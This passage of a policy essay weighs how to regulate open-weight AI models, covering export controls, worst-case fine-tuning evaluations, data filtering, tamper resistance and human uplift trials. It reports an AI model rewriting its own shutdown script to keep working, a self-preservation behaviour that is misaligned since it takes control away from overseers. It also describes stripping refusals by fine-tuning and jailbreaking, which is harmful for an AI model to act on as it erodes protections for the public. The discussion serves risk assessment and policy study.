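MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng on enforcement: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." On this view, a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies.

Hosted models, by contrast, can be withdrawn after release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar abilities. The order still took two models offline worldwide, which no letter to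 Z.ai could do to GLM-5.3.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most effective is the developer before it publishes. American rules have not always covered that stage. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, controlled certain closed weights but exempted published ones, so a company could avoid the control by publishing its model's weights.

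After publication, the remaining points of control are hosting sites and cloud companies, and MacCarthy would enforce a ban through them. He compares the ban to laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which some people break but which still keep the illegal material out of ordinary commerce. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, says the firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

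This works better for larger models. Most criminals would need a cloud company to run a model that requires eight expensive chips, but not one that runs on a laptop. Cloud companies also cannot easily tell which models their customers run on rented machines, and MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are largely beyond the reach of American law. Enforcement at these points would make a banned model inconvenient for amateurs to use but would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service, which is a strong reason to hold the review before publication.

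### Large firms and concentrated power

A large company can pay for approval more easily than a small one. A $5 million review would be 1% of a $500 million training budget but half of a $10 million one. There is also a political concern. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. An article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would require developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy the core of open access.

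Requiring approval only from developers near the frontier, who already spend heavily, would partly address this. Governments could also run the tests themselves, as CAISI does. The rule would have to cover original models and exempt most derivatives, because no agency could review the more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen. But a few companies would still control the strongest models if those models can't pass, and supporters of strict proof have to accept that drawback.

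In the United States, the Constitution may limit the power of whoever grants the licences. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. Such protections could conflict with the precautionary view, which requires a model to be shown safe before release. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to carry the burden of proof in court. If judges applied that rule to weights, the government could not block a release for long by failing to decide.

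### Proof for every use

A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test, which is why Buytaert gave up his idea of an FDA for software. A developer that had to prove every use safe could never publish such a model.

Drug approval doesn't require proof of safety for every use. The FDA approves a medicine for particular uses, and doctors may then prescribe it for others. A safety case for open weights could name particular dangers instead of particular uses. The developer would have to show, for example, that the model gives little help with making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, but would not have to prove anything about bad legal advice.

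This makes the task finite, but it leaves out dangers nobody has thought to name. Carpenter and Ezell's point about deep uncertainty applies here. A regulator could require general evidence on unexpected behaviour, such as open-ended testing by outsiders, but it couldn't reasonably refuse release for lack of evidence about a harm nobody has imagined, because every model would fail. The default of no release can work only when tests for a listed danger are missing or inconclusive.

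## Does testing before release show what an altered model can do?

HRA Pharma sold the same norgestrel tablets that it had tested. An AI developer can also test a model before publishing its weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can turn them into a model that nobody has tested.

A model that passed its evaluation can have altered versions that would have failed, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, and no mechanism exists for evaluating those versions before people use them. Other people then alter them again, so each generation can drift further from what the developer tested. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

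According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A hospital that trains a model on its own records might remove some of the model's refusals without noticing, and the developer's published test results would not show the loss.

### Why an ordinary test gives only a lower limit

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did during the test. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer or had no access to the web. Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and can give it web access.

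Let *C* be the highest score that an attacker with a given budget could get from any version of the model he is able to make. He can always leave the model as it is, so *C* can't be lower than the released model's score. In worst-case testing, the developer plays the attacker. Its staff remove the refusals, train the model toward dangerous tasks and measure it again. If the attacker could afford the same changes, then:

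score of the released model ≤ best score the testers reach ≤ *C*

Worst-case testing therefore gives a better estimate of *C*, but the estimate is still a lower limit, because an attacker may think of something the testers didn't.

The difference between the first two scores can be large. OpenAI gave its open model gpt-oss a set of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored about 0% because it always refused. After OpenAI altered it, the model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Part of the gain came from new skill and part from the model no longer refusing.

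David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and proposes, as a partial remedy, that before testing, developers describe the technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time of the attacker they have in mind.

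This wouldn't resolve Krueger's objection, but it would make the results easier to interpret. A "worst case" is always the worst that a particular attacker could do, and we can infer very little about what a state laboratory could do from a result for a lone amateur with $500.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the imagined attacker as someone who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

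The researchers first trained a version that almost never refused an unsafe request and was otherwise about as capable as before. They then trained it further in each field. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mix of public, internal and artificially generated data. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 challenges from hacking contests.

They compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its term for capability that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

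| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology benchmarks | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Generally the best of the open models, sometimes by very little; worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
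| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Slightly above the unaltered gpt-oss, but within the margin of error |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | OpenAI expected a human professional to solve all of them |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from the browser, and neither did much for hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and even the version trained to use a browser for them found useful information online only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

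Giving the model more attempts raised its scores more reliably. The researchers estimated that with 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge, it would solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Gpt-oss therefore probably adds less to existing risk than the biology scores suggest. OpenAI probably also underestimated *C* itself, because its training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used simple tools. A patient attacker might have got further than they did.

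OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either field. The researchers thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download. Their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### The outside review of OpenAI's method

OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the experiments before it finished them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. For example, it trained the model on data that more closely resembled the laboratory-protocol test, the only biology evaluation on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

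METR considered five of its urgent requests met. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the altered model usually scored below o3, but they can't tell how close either model came to the thresholds.

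The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, so that the next user could benefit from the training without paying for it.

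### What has changed since gpt-oss

The study's benchmarks quickly became outdated. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored zero on the simulated networks unless it had hints. About a year later, in Anthropic's trial, the open model GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a popular browser. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months. The lag is longer for cyber tasks, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the leading closed models.

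A developer that repeats OpenAI's comparison today will find it easier to show that a new model adds little to what people can already download, because GLM-5.3 is available. Setting a ceiling will be harder, because few new flagship models would score below o3, the model OpenAI used. OpenAI's researchers foresaw part of this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

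The disappointing results from cyber training on gpt-oss may not hold for newer models either. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed long tasks badly, specialised training had little to build on. A model that can work for a day with little supervision, as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's trial, might gain much more from it. The gpt-oss results can't show whether it would, so each new model needs its own test.

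### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's example before publishing Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in 2026. It began with ordinary tests of the models it planned to release. These covered the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to apply it, and many other kinds of misuse. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

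Four outside organisations then received early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

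None of them found a capability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

Because users can remove refusals, Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its tests for weapons and hacking. The altered versions gave no new help and were comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

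This is better evidence than most developers offer, but Thinking Machines assumed a less ambitious attacker than OpenAI did. It describes training the variants to stop refusing requests, but not to improve their biology or hacking skills. In OpenAI's biology tests, skills training accounted for part of the improvement. Thinking Machines also published its conclusions about Inkling without scores, so readers can't tell whether "comparable" means a difference of one point or ten.

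The conclusion is also specific to July 2026. It was a reasonable basis for releasing a model that Thinking Machines placed behind the frontier, but it would be a poor basis for releasing one that no open model matches. This is why the company expects its approach to change as its models improve.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with and without additional guardrails of a kind a provider can run on its servers. DeepSeek released the model on August 13 and the assessment appeared in late November, so it could not have informed the release. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek, its client, agreed to the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings.

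The testers compared V4 Pro 0813 with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April version. They found its dangerous capabilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas they examined. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on some biology benchmarks. The ranking is plausible, since CAISI had placed the April version about eight months behind the frontier.

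The guardrails mattered most in a test of whether the model would allow itself to be shut down. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model worked in an environment containing a script that would shut it down once its task was done. The model rewrote such scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and continued working.

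The guarded figure understates the rate for a downloaded copy by a factor of more than three. It is much less clear whether either figure predicts behaviour outside a test. Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of knowing it was in an evaluation, so it advises caution. Faisal reports such signs in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. A model that recognises an artificial puzzle may treat the script as part of it.

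Faisal also notes that the public summary doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 25, a result of 40% would be compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 61%; with 250, the range would be about 34% to 46%. The finding is probably not due to chance, though. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

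Concordia AI's jailbreak results concern deliberate misuse more directly. When testers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave the guardrails out.

All this testing was "black-box", meaning the testers sent requests through an API and studied the answers without altering the weights. The unguarded results therefore show how V4 Pro behaves for a user who downloads it and runs it unchanged, but not what someone could get by retraining it. DeepSeek's December policy of retesting without external guardrails would leave the same gap unless the company also tests altered versions. Because the weights were already public, Concordia AI or anyone else with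 enough computing power could have altered and tested the model themselves.

### How often developers test for alteration

Most developers of open models have published much less than OpenAI or Thinking Machines. In March 2026, before Inkling came out, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They warned that without shared tests for tampering, a developer could do well on evaluations by adding superficial safeguards.

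They also consider it too narrow to test only fine-tuning. People can edit a model's stored knowledge, remove parts of it or steer its internal activity while it runs, so an evaluation that tries only one kind of change may miss an easier one. Few ready-made tools exist for testing the full range, so each developer has to build its own.

In May, the research organisation RAND published a wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss the risks particular to open ones. They proposed four "proportional evaluation" practices and checked whether 37 families of open models, released from 2025 through April 2026, met them. One family met all four, and most met none.

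The count means that outsiders have little published evidence about altered versions of most open models. A regulator who wanted to compare a new release with earlier ones would often have only the scores of unmodified models. The count doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Many may be too weak to need such tests, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### Filtering the training data

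Tests of a hosted model would be better evidence about a downloaded one if the model's safeguards survived alteration. Refusals don't survive it, because a model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge. If the developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to train the model on the missing subject, which takes more data and expertise than removing its refusals.

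O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with that study, filtering significantly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, but it removed many harmless documents. Thinking Machines cites the same work as early evidence that filtering can lower scores on dangerous tasks without damaging unrelated abilities.

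OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of that cut, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. It trained both models to stop refusing. They then did about equally well on biology, so the cut had no clear effect.

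These results conflict less than they seem to. Discarding half of a dataset at random is a weak way to remove a fact, because the same fact usually appears in many documents. If it appears in ten, the chance of losing all ten copies is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to find and remove the relevant documents. Casper and colleagues likewise suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but they point out that developers rarely state in model cards how much data they removed.

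Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagents work under which conditions, and that a model learns these from particular documents. In the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering built more durable safeguards when it covered an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targeted general tendencies, such as toxic language, or very narrow scientific topics.

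Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and a model trained without any insecure code would program poorly. Yet open models have advanced most visibly in hacking since 2025. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology, and developers have much less reason to expect it to work on the abilities that worried Anthropic in GLM-5.3.

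Even in biology, a filtered model may recover some of what it lost. A capable model might work out missing facts from related ones. It can also look them up on the internet, where they are still available. OpenAI's tests suggest that this matters, because access to a browser was one of the main reasons its altered model improved at biology.

A developer has to choose the filter before training and may not discover that it failed until the end, when the only complete remedy is to train the model again. A developer that starts to worry about biological misuse only when it is ready to publish would also have to retrain the model to use this method. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, will need much stricter filters.

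### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist harmful fine-tuning. Some use training meant to make later tampering less effective. Others use "unlearning" to try to erase dangerous knowledge the model has already acquired.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to make open models resist harmful fine-tuning have broadly struggled. It adds that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering.

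Developers had not widely adopted tamper-resistant safeguards. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* listed Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1 as having none. That month, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found filtering more promising but called technical protections for open models "immature" overall.

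Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make the work burdensome. If they are right, a developer that calls a safeguard tamper-resistant should also say how much money, data and skill its testers needed to defeat it. Vonk, for example, estimates that GLM-5.3's safeguards can be removed for only $1,200.

A developer would then have to decide how much removing a safeguard must cost. It should compare that cost with the budget of the richest group likely to share its work, including companies that retrain the model for legitimate reasons, rather than with what a typical criminal could spend. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop most people only until somebody with $50,000 removed it and published the result.

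## Can studies of people predict misuse?

Even a dangerous altered model usually causes harm only if somebody wants to do harm with it and can follow through. The FDA's studies of label comprehension, self-selection and actual use test how people understand, choose and use medicines, and researchers could adapt each kind to AI models. But label comprehension and self-selection studies can predict only honest mistakes, so the best evidence on misuse comes from trials of what people manage to do with a model.

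### Do people read the documentation?

An open model's "label" is spread over several documents. The model card describes tests and intended uses, the licence sets legal conditions, and some developers add a policy that lists forbidden uses. In a comprehension study, researchers would show these documents to the engineers who deploy models and ask about imaginary cases. For example, a clinic has fine-tuned the model on its own patient records. Can it still rely on the developer's published safety results? (It can't, because fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards.)

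Researchers have mostly studied what developers write and what users do, which is easier than testing what people understand. Weixin Liang of Stanford and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Developers usually described how they had trained a model but filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose somewhat afterwards. Some people evidently look at the cards, but downloads don't show whether they understood them.

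The evidence on licences is less encouraging. In 2025 James Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases they followed from model to application, the project used a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. They couldn't tell why from the audit, because a programmer who never opened the licence leaves the same trace on GitHub as one who misread it or chose to ignore it. A comprehension study could help separate these groups, which would be useful because clearer wording helps only those who misread the licence.

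### The users who should abstain

Among the FDA's possible endpoints for a self-selection study, the share of unsuitable people who decline the product matters most for open weights. With norgestrel, the unsuitable people were mostly women with a medical condition, who had good reason to answer correctly. Someone who wants to make a weapon is also unsuitable, but he can understand a warning and download the model anyway.

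Suppose 10,000 people download a model. Of these, 200 would unknowingly use it for something it does badly, such as choosing drug doses, and another ten intend serious harm. A clear warning persuades 150 of the 200 to abstain, but none of the ten. Overall, 71% of the unsuitable users (150 of 210) abstain, which looks respectable for a label but doesn't show that the warning failed to deter any of the most dangerous people.

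Researchers would have to study those ten separately, and they have no way to find them. HRA Pharma could recruit 206 women with current or past breast cancer and check how many declined the pill. Researchers can't recruit a similar group of would-be poisoners, and any who volunteered would have good reason to lie.

Labels are still worth improving for the sake of the 200, but a developer shouldn't count a good model card as protection against deliberate misuse.

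### Pseudoephedrine

Drug regulators have faced deliberate misuse, and pseudoephedrine is a closer parallel here than norgestrel. It is a decongestant that most people with a cold can take without seeing a doctor, but it is also used to make illegal methamphetamine. A label comprehension study would not have revealed this problem, because the buyers who caused it knew what they were buying.

Congress instead changed how shops sell the drug. Under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in March 2006, shops must keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification, record each sale and limit how much one person can buy. Customers still don't need a prescription under federal law. Some states had begun introducing similar rules in 2004.

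The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in 2013. Authorities had found roughly 24,000 methamphetamine labs and related sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number rose to about 15,000 by 2010. Producers had switched to a simpler method for small batches and taken up "smurfing", in which a group of people go from shop to shop and each buy the legal maximum.

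The economist Carlos Dobkin and two colleagues compared states that had restricted sales of methamphetamine ingredients at different times. They estimated in 2014 that the restrictions cut the number of labs by 36%, but found little sign that people used less methamphetamine. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, could supply the market instead. Having fewer home labs was still a gain, because they catch fire and poison their residents.

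Restricting pseudoephedrine sales also hurt honest customers. Many manufacturers replaced it with phenylephrine, which stores could keep on open shelves. In 2023 the FDA's advisers concluded that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant when taken by mouth.

The pseudoephedrine case supports some restrictions on access to AI models, since a barrier can reduce one kind of harm even if determined people get round it. But limits on pharmacy sales can work because methamphetamine producers have to keep buying more, whereas an attacker needs to download a model only once. The evidence also came from counting labs before and after the rules changed, and a developer can't test open release in the same way and then reverse it.

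### What an uplift trial measures

The nearest equivalent of an actual-use study is an uplift trial. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one access to AI models and the other only the internet, and compare how well they do on tasks that resemble parts of an attack. The difference is the "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main name for these studies, partly because it doesn't specify the direction of the effect. Bad advice from a model could make people do worse.

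Researchers in an uplift trial tell people what to attempt, whereas the women in HRA Pharma's actual-use study decided for themselves whether to take a tablet each day. An uplift trial therefore measures what people could do with a model but does not measure whether they would choose to do it.

### Biology in the laboratory and on a screen

The largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Those in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

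The tasks were proxies for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seemed to help with individual steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. People with AI also generally got further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

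Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they lacked practical skills that are easier to learn by watching someone. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' conversations with the models: the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

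Novices gained much more from AI on problems they could solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without AI scored 22%.

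This study was less rigorous than Active Site's. Only 47 of the participants were randomly assigned to a condition, while the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which a typical novice lacks. On one task the AI group did slightly worse, probably because everyone had received the key scientific paper and didn't need help finding it.

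The two results are compatible, because a person can answer a hard question about a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry it out. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were also not making full use of the models.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to the technically skilled, attempted three simulated attacks. Half the participants had AI tools.

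Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. It helped novices most with the opening questions, and this early help may have given them enough skill or confidence to continue.

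The finding was out of date within a month of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it needed no hacking knowledge and did little more than restart stuck processes.

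Uplift trials are harder to justify in cybersecurity if an AI agent can do nearly all the work of an attack. The human attacker then mainly contributes the decision to attack, so a test without participants gives much the same result. In 2025, researchers needed participants because success depended on what a person could do with a chatbot's advice. Biology still requires somebody to handle the cells, at least for now, so trials with people remain more informative there.

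### How many people a trial needs

When only five people succeed in one group and four in the other, the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Suppose that 5% of people would succeed without a model and 10% with it, so that the model doubles the number of capable attackers. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as the study's power. The FDA recommends the same minimum for self-selection studies. If they also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of people they need in each group is roughly:

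*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, 1.96 reflects the false-alarm rate and 0.84 reflects the power. For 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Rarer successes need far larger trials:

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
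|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With 75 people per group, the trial could have detected that difference. Biologists and experienced forecasters had also predicted higher rates, of 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

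The trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). If costs rose in proportion to the number of people, a trial with 430 in each group would cost almost $11 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since most costs are fixed. The author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took a team of four more than a year.

Some researchers would put less weight on statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that no study size is objectively best, and that a larger study is useful mainly because it captures more of the ways people and models work together. It suggests at least 100 people with AI access as a reasonable start for observing a kind of success that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, more than a third of such trials would still produce no successes.

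A clear increase in participants' success would therefore be a strong reason to keep the weights private, but a small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence for publishing them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, asks developers to state which effects their trial was large enough to detect. A developer can respond to an unclear result by adding protections to a hosted model, but does not have that option after an open release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

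### Volunteers are not attackers

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the protocol. An attacker may be willing to work for months unpaid, risk prison and start again after every failure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends payments that give participants similar motivation, but a large bonus also tempts people in the control group to use AI secretly. This seems to have been a small problem at Active Site, where four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

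People also decide whether to take part in a study, and on what terms. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the software developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed some of the work where AI would have helped most. Heavy AI users might also avoid a laboratory trial that could put them in the group without AI.

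Refusals make the results harder to apply to open weights. Half of the people using AI in the RAND trial had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone who has trained the refusals out of a downloaded model wouldn't lose time to those follow-ups. A developer that wanted a realistic trial would have to give volunteers the altered model, and few ethics boards would approve that for work on dangerous pathogens.

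### From a completed task to an attack

Active Site provided a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or combine the tasks. The RAND challenges had no defenders watching for intruders. A person who succeeds in a trial might therefore fail in the real world.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected that many of the people who gained skill would never attack anyone or would face other obstacles. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, and the same kinds of forecasters had overestimated success in the original trial.

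### Models that change during the trial

Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the study and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the AI group's results reflect a mixture of models. Keeping the original models throughout would have made the results easier to interpret, but those models were already being replaced. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

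The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. If a trial then showed that a hosted model was riskier than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. The author adds that this works only if a release can be reversed to some degree. For open weights, the trial would have to come before the release, and the developer would have to wait for it while competitors released newer models.

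### Experts

Trials with novices may also miss the people who could do the most damage. An average can hide a large effect on a few participants, and a small trial may not include anyone who would show such an effect. If one person in 100 had the background to turn a model's advice into something dangerous, a group of 77 would include no such person 46% of the time.

It isn't clear whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Novices seemed to benefit more in the RAND trial. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents, experienced teams gained considerably from AI while weaker teams did worse with it. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

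Total catastrophic harm may depend less on how much a model helps people on average than on what it newly enables the best-equipped group to do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more biological designs than before. A trial of that effect would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

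### Describing the attacker first

James Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing a model, which would partly address these problems. He read the safety policies of 12 AI developers and found that most said little about the attackers they had in mind. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, described a talented undergraduate in computer science with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Nvidia, Cohere and Naver described no attacker. As of April 2026, DeepSeek and other major developers of open models had mostly not published such descriptions, although they were the developers least able to do anything about misuse after release.

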